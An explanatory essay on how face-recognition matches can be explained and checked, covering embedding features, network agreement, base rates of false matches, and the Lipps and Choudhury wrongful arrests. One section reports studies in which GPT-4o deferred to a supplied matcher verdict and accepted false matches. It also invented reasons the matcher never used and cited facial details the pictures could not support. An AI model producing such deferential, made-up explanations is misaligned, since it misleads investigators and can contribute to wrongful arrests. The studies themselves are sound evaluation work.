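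They did not test false matches, for which the effect could be much larger. Suppose that two strangers have a similarity score of 0.15 and that their embeddings are both at right angles to a feature. Adding the feature to both with α at 0.4 raises the score to (0.15 + 0.16)/1.16, or 0.27, which is above AdaFace's threshold of 0.25. A change that barely affects a person's match with himself can therefore make two strangers match if it is applied to both.

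### Dividing a score among features

Features also offer a way to divide the score of a single match into parts. Here are two invented men whose embeddings have length 1 and consist entirely of named features. The feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

| Feature | First man | Second man | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
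| Broad nose | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Glasses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| High forehead | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each feature's contribution is the product of its strengths in the two embeddings. The contributions add up to 0.59, which is the dot product of the embeddings and, because both have length 1, also their cosine. The beards supply 0.49 of it, or 83%. A probe cannot show how much the score depends on the beards in this way. The dependence can be tested by removing the beard feature from both embeddings and comparing them again. What remains of each has a squared length of 0.51, and the remaining dot product is 0.10, so the new score is 0.10/0.51, or about 0.20. At a threshold of 0.25, the men no longer match. Photographs of the men after a shave might still match, since shaving would also expose their chins, which the beard feature does not describe.

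In a real dictionary, feature directions are not all at right angles. With 8,192 directions in a space of 512 dimensions they cannot be. Suppose that the directions for glasses and high forehead have a dot product of 0.2. The first man's glasses and the second man's forehead then add 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the score, although the men share neither feature. In general the score contains a term for every pair of features:

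$$\hat x\cdot\hat y=\sum_n\sum_m z_n\,u_m\,(d_n\cdot d_m)$$

Here $z_n$ and $u_m$ are the feature strengths in the two pictures. With 32 active features in each, as in SCOUT's dictionaries, there are 1,024 terms, and at most 32 of them compare a feature with itself. The overlaps between different features are small, about 0.05 on average, and can be positive or negative, so many of them cancel. In a particular match they may not cancel, and then part of the score does not come from any feature the two people share.

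The sum of features also misses part of the embedding. Todorov and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 between embeddings and their reconstructions. At 0.77, the reconstruction leaves out about 41% of the embedding's squared length, since 1 − 0.77² ≈ 0.41. If the missing parts of two embeddings pointed the same way, they could add 0.41 to the score, which is more than enough for a match with AdaFace, so an investigator who named every active feature could still overlook the reason for the match.

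Todorov and colleagues accept this loss because they use the dictionary to find features, which does not require an exact copy. The larger dictionaries of Rot and colleagues reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly, but they need hundreds of active features per picture. When two pictures have 400 active features each, the score splits into 160,000 terms, most involving features that nobody has named. Investigators must currently choose between a short list that leaves much out and a complete one that is too long to read.

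### Repeating a match on a second network

Someone who cannot explain a match may try the same pair on another system. How much a second match adds depends on how similar the two networks are. McNeely-White and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation or a linear map could convert one network's embeddings into another's with little loss. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) confirms this for newer networks, including KPRPE, and extends it to general models such as CLIP.

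They fitted a linear map between the embeddings of two networks, using 70% of the people in a collection. For the other 30%, they mapped a picture's embedding from the first network and searched for it in a gallery of embeddings from the second. The right person came first about 2% of the time without the map, and with it 97% of the time for networks trained on faces and 71% for general models. The gallery seems to have included the search picture itself, as processed by the second network, which would make the task easier. In a test on pairs of pictures, the face networks accepted between 64% and 97% of genuine pairs, depending on the collection, at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

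Two networks that arrange faces so similarly will often make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. If the errors were independent and each network had a false match rate of one in a million, both would falsely match the same pair only once in a trillion comparisons. The real rate must be far higher, but nobody can calculate it from these results because neither team counted how often two networks falsely match the same pair of strangers.

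Suppose one network makes 100 false matches, 50 because of something in the pictures that most networks respond to and 50 because of a peculiarity of that network. If a second network repeats 80% of the first kind and 5% of the second, it repeats 40 and 2.5 matches respectively, so 94% of the repeated matches come from something in the pictures. A repeated match is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the first network. It could still come from a shared lamp or camera rather than a likeness between the faces, because both networks received the same pixels. Other photographs of the same two people would help more to distinguish these causes.

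Shared training data can make the agreement even less informative. In the compatibility study, ArcFace and KPRPE were trained on the WebFace4M collection, and AdaFace and MagFace on MS1MV2. If a collection lists two look-alikes under one name, the networks trained on it may all match them because of that labeling error. McNeely-White and colleagues note that some similarity is expected between networks trained on the same labels, so they included networks with no labels in common. Those networks could also be mapped onto each other, so shared labels don't fully explain the similarity.

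Training collections with different names can overlap. Glint360K, for example, combines several older collections. Anyone checking a result with a second network therefore needs to know which people were in each network's training data, but the makers of many commercial systems do not publish this. When the overlap is unknown, a disagreement can be more useful than another match, because it suggests that the link depends on something particular to one network, provided that both thresholds correspond to the same false match rate.

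## Explanations of a match written by multimodal language models

Splitting a match score among hundreds of features gives an explanation too long to read. A multimodal language model, which takes pictures and text as input and writes text, produces a short one in seconds. A user shows it two face pictures, sometimes adds the similarity score from a face-recognition system, and asks whether the pictures show the same person and why. The model's answer describes jawlines, eyebrows and noses in ordinary sentences.

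A multimodal language model writes its explanation of a match from the pictures and whatever the user types into the prompt, so the explanation does not describe how the face-recognition system reached its score. AdaFace, for example, computes the score from two embeddings, and the language model receives neither. The language model generates text that is likely to follow from its input, and it can write fluent reasons for a wrong score as easily as for a right one.

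### How the question changes the answer

In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 200 pairs of images from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. They chose 50 pairs for each of AdaFace's four possible results: a false match, a missed match, a correct match and a correct rejection.

The researchers asked GPT-4o about each pair in three ways. In the first prompt, they named AdaFace, gave its score and verdict, and asked GPT-4o to explain why the pictures showed the same person, with different wording if AdaFace had rejected the pair. In the second, they gave the score of an unnamed face-recognition model and asked for an explanation. In the third, they mentioned no system or score and asked whether the pictures showed the same person. The table shows how many of the 50 pairs GPT-4o got right.

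| AdaFace's result | AdaFace named, score and verdict given | Unnamed model, score given | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| Missed genuine pair | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Correct match | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct rejection | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Sony and colleagues call these figures the accuracy of the explanations, but the figures measure only whether the verdict is correct, so an answer with the right verdict and the wrong reasons counts as correct.

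GPT-4o rejected all 50 false matches when it had only the pictures, but accepted 44 of them when the prompt also contained AdaFace's verdict. Sony and colleagues report that it often listed differences between the two strangers, such as eye spacing or jaw width, and still concluded that they were the same person.

Naming the matcher also changed the content of the explanations. For one false match, GPT-4o wrote, "AdaFace explains the match by aligning eye spacing, nose shape, and lip proportions". But AdaFace produces a list of unlabelled numbers, and GPT-4o had no access to them. GPT-4o probably based this sentence on what people commonly write about face recognition. Sony and colleagues say that GPT-4o based such answers on AdaFace's known criteria, but nobody has established that AdaFace uses these criteria.

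The counts do not show how much the name alone mattered, because the second prompt also left out the verdict and the leading question. The rise from 6 to 12 correct answers on false matches could be chance. The rise from 10 to 38 on missed genuine pairs is too large for that, but any of the three changes could have caused it.

Including a face-recognition score in the prompt can change how GPT-4o describes the faces. In one false match, AdaFace gave a score of 0.7915 to two pictures of blonde women in profile. GPT-4o described their jawlines and nose shapes as closely aligned when the prompt included this score, but as noticeably different when it had only the pictures.

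An explanation may also fail to mention what changed the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) examines how hints in a question affect models that handle pictures and text, by comparing questions that differ only in whether the hint points to the right answer. In one example, the model says that it is following the hint. In another, its reasoning suddenly changes direction without giving the hint as the reason.

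The same design would work for faces. An experimenter could show a model the same pair of pictures with a score of 0.2 and with a score of 0.8, repeating each version several times because the answers vary from run to run. If the answers described the noses as "similar" only with the higher score, the description would depend on the score as well as the pictures.

### The case for written explanations

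Sony and colleagues are much more optimistic about these explanations. They found that GPT-4o consistently pointed to meaningful details, including eyebrow shape, wrinkles and the contour of the hairline. With the neutral prompt, it also corrected all 100 of AdaFace's errors in the sample. In some cases it detected that the software had cropped the faces differently, or that one crop showed a different person. They conclude that such models can give accurate, detailed explanations that do not depend on any embedding or score, and that these explanations agree well with how people analyse faces.

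Noticing a bad crop is useful because the crop can explain a false match that has nothing to do with the two people's faces. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* consists of public photographs, many of well-known people, and GPT-4o may have learned some of these faces together with their names. It could then reach the right verdict by recognising the people and describe features such as their noses afterwards. AdaFace had also misjudged half of the pairs, so almost any system that makes different mistakes would do better on them.

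Sony and colleagues value the model's independence, which makes it useful as a second check. But that independence also means the model's reasons for rejecting a pair can't explain why AdaFace accepted it.

### Details that the pictures do not show

Three of the four researchers who made that comparison were more sceptical the following year. In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 pairs from IJB-S, a collection with surveillance images and extreme head poses. They found that even when the verdict was right, the explanation frequently relied on facial details that the pictures did not support or that nobody could check.

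In Sony, Jain and Ross's opening example, GPT-4o correctly matches a profile with a frontal view. It lists a similar nose, a prominent jawline, similar ears and consistent eye shape, and adds that the profile affects how much of the nose and lips is visible. The researchers highlight several of the claimed similarities as impossible to verify. They do not report how many explanations contained such details, so readers cannot convert "frequently" into a rate.

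The models judged pairs more accurately when they were given results from face-recognition systems. With scores from six systems, GPT-4o correctly judged 69.0% of genuine pairs and 76.9% of impostor pairs. When the prompt also included each system's decision, these figures rose to 75.1% and 98.6%. With the same information, Gemini reached 95.9% and 91.2%.

Much of this improvement may come from repeating the decisions in the prompt, and GPT-4o might even have done better by copying one of them. In the 2025 comparison, AdaFace alone accepted 92.85% of genuine pairs from IJB-S at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the same rate used for the supplied decisions. A commercial system that Sony, Jain and Ross tested got 99.69% of genuine pairs and all the impostor pairs right. The language models were therefore adding explanations to the results of more accurate systems, and the extra information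 did not consistently make those explanations more faithful to the pictures.

### A likelihood ratio for text

Sony, Jain and Ross also used a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly an explanation supports a match. The ratio compares how probable the explanation's text is if the pair is genuine with how probable it is if the pair is an impostor pair.

They first gave a language model 13,200 pairs from another collection, together with the right answers, and had it write an explanation for each. A separate network turned each text into 1,536 numbers, and a statistical method compressed these into a shorter list, $z$. The researchers then described the lists from genuine pairs with a combination of four bell curves, $P_0$, and those from impostor pairs with another four, $P_1$. For a new explanation, they compute

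$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{P_0(z)}{P_1(z)},\qquad S=\frac{\Lambda(z)}{1+\Lambda(z)}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that $z$ is a single number and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for genuine pairs and −1 for impostor pairs. At $z = 0.5$, the value for a new explanation, the genuine curve has a height of 0.352 and the impostor curve has a height of 0.130. Their ratio, Λ, is about 2.7, so the explanation is about 2.7 times as typical of genuine pairs as of impostor pairs. S is 2.7/3.7, or about 0.73.

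If the curves were accurate for new texts, S would be the probability that the pair is genuine when half of all pairs are genuine. If only one pair in 1,000 were genuine, the probability for the same text would be about 0.3%.

The formula does not use the pictures, so the sentence "both have a narrow nose" gets the same Λ whether the noses are narrow, wide or hidden behind a scarf. Sony, Jain and Ross acknowledge this and call the ratio a proxy, since a text full of invented details can still be typical of genuine pairs. A test of faithfulness would have to compare the claims with the pictures, or with the effect of changing the pictures, as tests of saliency maps try to do.

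The texts also contain the verdict, so Λ may largely measure whether an explanation concludes that the pictures match. This is a problem because the training texts were written with the right answers supplied. Suppose that 99% of the training texts for genuine pairs and 1% of those for impostor pairs say "match". The word alone would then have a ratio of 99. In the test, Gemini did not know the answers and gave that verdict for 95.9% of genuine pairs and 6.1% of impostor pairs, a ratio of only about 16. Sony, Jain and Ross expect the change from training to test to matter little because the text network captures meaning. However, a wrong verdict also has a clear meaning, and the curves are based on hardly any examples of wrong verdicts.

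When the prompt included match scores alone, GPT-4o's two groups of texts separated less well than with no scores on all five measures they report, although they write that supplying scores improves the separation. On one of these measures, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, the value fell from 0.22 to 0.18. It rose to 0.25 when the prompt also included the decisions. The model may have handled the scores poorly because there were six of them, on different scales.

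### Connecting the text to the matcher

One way to narrow the gap is to give the language model the face embeddings. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) feed a face-recognition network's embeddings of two pictures into GPT-2, a small language model, and train it to write a comparison of the pictures.

The training texts limit what this can achieve. Another language model, Llama, wrote them by describing each face separately and then merging the two descriptions into a comparison, with access to the right answer. VerLM learns to write similar text. In one example, about two pictures of the same woman, the only minor difference given is "the level of detail regarding facial hair". This seems to be a difference between Llama's two descriptions rather than between the pictures.

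Hannan and colleagues say that people checked the texts Llama wrote, and VerLM reproduces those texts better than two simpler designs do. But this does not show that the embeddings matched for the reasons given, because training rewards VerLM for producing Llama's reasons even when the face-recognition network used different ones.

In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) instead first measure how the score changes when they remove named areas of the face from both pictures, as in their 2024 study. A language model then describes these changes in words, so a reader can check a statement that the eyes raised the score against the measurement. The explanations still have the weaknesses of the masking method, including the shared blank areas it creates. Participants in their user study preferred explanations based on named features to ordinary heat maps, but the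 preferred explanations may not be more accurate.

### Combining several models

Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues tested whether several models could check one another in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026). They gave four newer models (Gemma 4, InternVL3, Ovis 2.6 and Qwen3-VL) 200,000 pairs of images from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, half of which showed the same person. Each model gave a justification and a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then passed the results of two models to a third, which gave a final score.

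The table shows the lowest equal error rate for each kind of information the third model received. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostor pairs accepted equals the share of genuine pairs rejected.

| Information given to the third model | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Two scores | 1.17% |
| Two scores and justifications | 1.22% |
| Two scores and the pictures | 1.08% |
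| Two scores, justifications and the pictures | 1.06% |

One combination of models had a rate of 1.06%, compared with 1.30% for Gemma alone, so combining models helped a little, but the justifications made almost no difference. The best dedicated face-recognition network had a rate of 5.57%. However, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the same combination missed 30.5% of genuine pairs, while AdaFace missed 6.1%.

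Even AdaFace's 6.1% may be misleadingly high. In the 2025 comparison, it missed less than 1% on the same collection at the same setting, although with different pairs. Estrada-Real and colleagues gave the dedicated networks automatically cropped faces and the language models the full pictures. If the cropping software sometimes selected the wrong person in a group photograph, the networks could not have got that pair right.

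When two models disagreed strongly, for example with scores of 0.95 and 0.00, the third usually favoured the lower score. Estrada-Real and colleagues suggest that the third model used the justifications to settle the disagreement. But they compare this with score-only results from models that mostly agreed, so the third model might have favoured the lower score even without the justifications.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also read the explanations for selected difficult pairs. All four models gave high scores to one pair of strangers. Gemma scored the pair 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. The researchers judge this explanation specific and based on visible features, though the verdict is wrong. They did not rate explanations automatically, because no reference answer exists for why two faces should or should not match.

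The written explanations were most useful for pictures with several people. In one case, they indicated that two models had compared the wrong faces, and Gemma, which also had the pictures, rejected those models' low scores. In another, Ovis gave a similarity of 0.9 to two people who were both in the first picture, then averaged this with the other models' scores. The scores alone would not have revealed either mistake. To check whether a model compared the wrong faces, one can crop out the other people and ask again.

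### From a description to a test

A language model can suggest possible causes that an investigator has not thought of. A linear probe tests only the traits that somebody has labelled, and a saliency map marks a region of the image without identifying what is there. For the two blonde women in profile, GPT-4o listed their similar hair and identical lighting as well as their noses and jaws. The hair or the lighting could have raised AdaFace's score, but GPT-4o could not determine whether either did.

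An investigator can test both ideas on AdaFace by changing the direction of the light in one picture and, in a separate edit, the colour of the hair, while allowing for the effect of the editing itself. If the score falls much further when the light changes than when the hair colour does, the lighting becomes a plausible cause of the match. If neither change has much effect, the investigator should look for another cause, even if GPT-4o described the hair and light correctly.

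## What a single surprising match can and cannot show

Teachers of machine learning have long warned students with a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified the other half without error. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than guessing. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

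The story also came up in the dispute over Wang and Kosinski's sexual-orientation classifier. In the New York Times's 2017 coverage, Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a version in which the network sorted American tanks from Russian ones. People similarly cite surprising face matches as proof that nobody understands what these systems do. How much a single case can prove depends on where it came from and how many unremarkable cases went unreported.

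### A story without a source

The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original tank experiment and collected the competing versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the photographs show tanks on sunny days and empty forest on cloudy ones. In another, the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network learned the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, blamed a difference in brightness between two developed rolls of film. Some people date the experiment to the early days of neural networks, others to the Gulf War of 1991. Those who cite a source usually cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the citations go back no further. Dreyfus called the story a legend in a 1992 article but dropped that word in a book published the same year.

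Branwen did find a real project that may lie behind the legend. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and other engineers at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had attended a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks that Fredkin was probably responding to Kanal's project, and that people who retold his suggestion turned it into a finding. The Philco-Ford engineers had removed overall brightness from their pictures, so their system was unlikely to have relied on it.

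It is a guess that Fredkin heard a talk about this project, and an unsuccessful search can't prove that no such experiment took place, particularly when the Army kept some reports secret. But the versions contradict one another on almost every detail, so most must be wrong, and nobody can say which, if any, is true.

Networks do sometimes classify images by incidental details of how the photographs were taken. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Students photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The kinship benchmark contained a similar shortcut, and a classifier that detected only whether two faces came from the same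 photo scored 90.2% on it.

Branwen argues that such shortcuts are real but seldom ruin a working system. Developers now train networks on large, varied collections and randomly change the brightness of the pictures, and people often use the resulting systems successfully in new settings. If the problem were common and serious, he argues, people would have better examples than a story nobody can trace. But Branwen probably undercounts the shortcuts that nobody notices. Dietterich's classifier did well in its tests, and a team that didn't make a saliency map would have had nothing to report. To find out how common the failure is, researchers would have to examine a representative set of systems, including those that seem to work. A doubtful story can illustrate how a network succeeds for the wrong reason, as an invented example could, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

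### Fifty false links among 10,000 people

Even well-documented cases can mislead if people select them for being striking. Suppose someone has one picture each of 10,000 different people and compares every picture with every other. Each person can be paired with 9,999 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 9{,}999}{2}=49{,}995{,}000$$

A collection of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, about 50 of these pairs will match on average. This average holds even if the comparisons are not independent, as long as the FMR is right for these people. Doubling the collection to 20,000 people roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which raises the average number of false matches to about 200.

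Each person in the original collection is compared with only 9,999 others and has about a 1% chance of a false match. Two strangers who learn that the system has linked them may consider only their own pair and call the match a one-in-a-million event. Across all the comparisons, however, finding no such matches would be much more surprising than finding one.

Some of the 50 links will seem meaningful by coincidence. Two strangers have about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so the chance that at least one of the 50 linked pairs does is about 13%. People would be just as impressed if both strangers had the same rare job or had grown up in the same small town. If there are ten possible coincidences like these, each as likely as a shared birthday and independent of the others, the chance of at least one among the 50 pairs rises to about 75%. Someone who reports only the two matching strangers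 with the same birthday leaves out the 49 other links and nearly 50 million pairs that did not match.

New photographs of the same two people provide a fairer test, because nobody selected them for their high score. If the new photographs also match, the two people probably have similar faces or wear something similar in every picture. Even then, they may just be one of the look-alike pairs that a collection of this size contains.

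Police searches involve far more comparisons. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that British forces run more than 25,000 searches a month on a national database of over 19 million custody pictures. If each search compared one image with every picture, that would be about 475 billion comparisons a month. An FMR of one in a billion, a thousand times stricter than in the example above, would still produce about 475 false matches. The real figure may be quite different, since some search algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery and police may look at candidates who score below a strict threshold.

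Reporters hear only of the few errors that lead to an arrest and a complaint. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a US research group, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests that followed a face-recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, citing Fox News. The article also quotes Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who says that police in some cases deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. Sixteen is therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches led to arrests.

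### Four meanings of "nobody knows why"

People may call a match unexplained only because nobody has investigated it. Rita El Khoury did not know why Google Photos had identified her husband in pictures taken from behind, but Google had an explanation when she asked. An investigator with two matching pictures and access to the software can test the match by covering parts of the faces, trying other photographs or changing the lighting. Until someone investigates, the lack of an explanation reveals little about the network.

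In other cases, the company that sells the system knows more than it will say about details such as the training pictures, the version of the model or the threshold. A contract, a regulator or a court could force it to share them. In the Stanford Law Review essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle argues that secrecy about data and design, along with claims that the models are unknowable, leaves the public with little idea of how AI systems reach their results. But the two problems need different remedies, because a court order can end secrecy but cannot produce an explanation that the company's own engineers don't have.

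Engineers may also know what generally causes such matches without knowing what caused this one. For example, beards make false matches between bearded men more common, but a particular pair may have matched for another reason.

The available methods may fail even when researchers have full access to the network. Different saliency maps can mark different parts of the face for the same match, and a short list of features can leave out much of the information in an embedding. Such results support the claim that learned systems are inherently hard to understand. A particular match counts as an example only if someone has tried to explain it with these methods and failed, and newspaper accounts of surprising matches rarely describe such an attempt.

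### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through face-recognition software. The software, made by Clearview AI, returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

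Fargo police sought a warrant, and officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She left jail 163 days later, on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she was in Tennessee during the frauds. Gulf News reports that part of her time in a Tennessee jail also involved unrelated probation violations.

The software matched two pictures, one of which was the picture on the fake card. In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, pointed out that the face on a fake card may not belong to the person using it. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, he said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that surveillance photographs of the woman in the bank had also gone through the software. An early account, Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition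 mismatch, lax police work*, described the match as coming from surveillance video.

Zibolski's explanation leaves open whose face was on the card. If it showed another woman, the software confused two people. If somebody had copied Lipps's own picture from the internet onto the card, the software matched her correctly and the police drew the wrong conclusion. Comparing the card with her social-media pictures might settle the question. *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that detectives later sent surveillance images to a state intelligence centre, whose analysts found other possible suspects. That fits with the card and the cameras showing different women, but a different algorithm or gallery could also have changed the results.

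If the software did confuse two women, the error could have happened without any unusual cause. Clearview's gallery contains billions of pictures, according to Vagle, so some false matches are likely even at a very low FMR. To judge how unusual this match was, an investigator would need its score, the threshold and the other candidates. Neither FOX 9 nor Biometric Update's early article gives any of these.

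Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million in September 2026, and the two sides describe the police work after the match very differently. Her complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that Heck sought the warrant without corroborating the match, that Lipps did not look like the woman in the surveillance video and that no bank witness had identified her. It also alleges that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead and did not seek a warrant.

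The city and Heck deny that he presented the lead as a positive identification or failed to investigate further, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods, but acknowledge that Fargo police had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in its use. By 2 December 2026, the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

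Vagle writes that the police do not know exactly how the software reached its result. This is probably true, but they could have avoided the arrest without knowing. The bank records that cleared Lipps existed before her arrest, and comparing the card with the surveillance pictures might have raised doubts. What people assumed and failed to check can largely explain her detention, even if the match itself remains unexplained.

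### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at home in Southampton. They arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a town 100 miles away that he had never visited, and held him for almost ten hours. *Automated facial recognition software*, a notice from his barrister's chambers, Doughty Street, dates the arrest to 8 January 2026. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Thames Valley Police had used software that matched him with footage of the burglar. British police search the national database with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. Choudhury's picture was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

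Wilding and Booth give neither the similarity score nor Choudhury's place on the candidate list, and without them readers learn little from the word "match". In another case Wilding describes, South Wales Police wrongly arrested a man who had been 32nd on a list of suggested matches.

Thames Valley Police later told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", while a spokesperson told the reporters that it was based on the officers' visual assessment after the match and was not influenced by racial profiling. Both explanations could be true, since the software may have suggested the wrong man and the officers may then have agreed. But their agreement was not independent evidence, because the software had picked him out for his likeness to the burglar. An explanation given after a complaint is also a poor substitute for notes officers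 made before the arrest about which features they compared.

The force's admission that bias "may" have contributed does not establish the cause either. Bias is a plausible contributor because the algorithm has a higher false-positive rate for Asian people, but an algorithm with an equally low error rate for every group might have made the same match.

Choudhury thought an officer had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and decided to arrest him. Wilding reports that Choudhury learned about the software only a week later, after he had complained. He may be right about the officers, but he had no way to know what the algorithm had responded to. He also told Wilding and Booth that the burglar looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips, different eyes and no beard. A person would weigh such differences heavily, but a network's similarity scores often differ from people's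 judgments of which strangers look alike.

Gould (2026), Choudhury's solicitor, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that officers ignored several warning signs: Choudhury lived far from the crime, he had no convictions, and his picture was more than four years old. The first two bear on whether police should have arrested him but cannot explain the match. The picture's age might help explain it, because the burglar looked much younger than Choudhury does now. Police took another picture of him in January 2026 and could compare the burglar's image with both. If only the older picture, from 2021, scored high, his younger appearance or something about that photograph would be a likely cause. Editing the curls out of one picture, with a control for the editing, would test whether the hair mattered.

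Court proceedings in the two cases have so far revealed little about the software. Choudhury's lawyers are pursuing a claim for false imprisonment and breaches of data-protection, human-rights and equality law. News coverage of both cases up to early December 2026 mentions no court order to disclose a score, a candidate list or algorithm details. Choudhury learned of the match through his complaint, and Fargo disclosed in its answer to the lawsuit that it had no written policy.

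A 2024 federal court settlement requires Detroit detectives to document independent, reliable evidence before they seek an arrest warrant following a face-recognition match, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. A match followed by a line-up identification is not enough. As the article describes them, the rules do not require anyone to explain the match.

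### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near a marked police vehicle scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a list of people the police were looking for. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 scanned faces and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force puts the share of incorrect alerts at 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of scans. As a share of the 292 alerts, the nine incorrect ones make up 3.1%, or about one in 32.

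The table compares the final figures with an interim update that Eurasia Review cites and with first-week figures from Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

| Figures published | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Errors per scan | Errors per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
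| Interim update | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | about 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

An officer who has just received an alert needs the number of errors per alert, which shows how often an alert points to the wrong person. Errors per scan measure the risk to a random passer-by. The decline in the table may be chance, since one more error in the first week would have raised that week's share of wrong alerts from 6.1% to 9.1%. Even for the whole trial, nine errors in 292 alerts are compatible with a long-run share of about 1.5% to 6%.

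The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk past. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. If it made errors there at the trial's average rate per scan, one or two of those alerts, about a tenth, would have been wrong. If no one in a crowd were on the list, every alert would be wrong, however accurate the algorithm.

The error rate per comparison is another measure, and the closest to an FMR. Biometric Update reports that the watchlist had around 4,000 people. If it stayed that size and held one picture of each person, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, or roughly 610 million for each incorrect alert. Even at such a low error rate per comparison, one alert in 32 can be wrong.

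The police counted the errors themselves, and their figures do not include people on the list who walked past without causing an alert. The 3.1% also cannot be applied to the searches that led to Lipps and Choudhury. In a live search, an officer can speak to the person and check who they are on the spot. In those two cases, police used a picture of an unknown person to search a far larger gallery, which may not have contained that person. Western Australia Police Force states that an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest.

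### What to record about a match

An outsider can check a surprising match only if someone has kept the evidence. Eurasia Review recommends that police keep the original search image, the candidate list where the law allows it, the search conditions, the reviewing officer's judgement and every later step that relied on the match. Finding out what caused the match also requires some technical details.

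| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Both original images, with all crops and edits | To see what the software compared, which was uncertain at first in the Lipps case |
| Name and version of the model | To repeat the comparison, since scores from different algorithms are not comparable |
| Similarity score and threshold | To look up how often impostor pairs score as high on that version |
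| Size and make-up of the gallery | To estimate how many false matches to expect |
| Full candidate list with scores | To see whether the person stood out or ranked 32nd |
| Repeat runs and controls | To separate a stable link from an accident of one picture |

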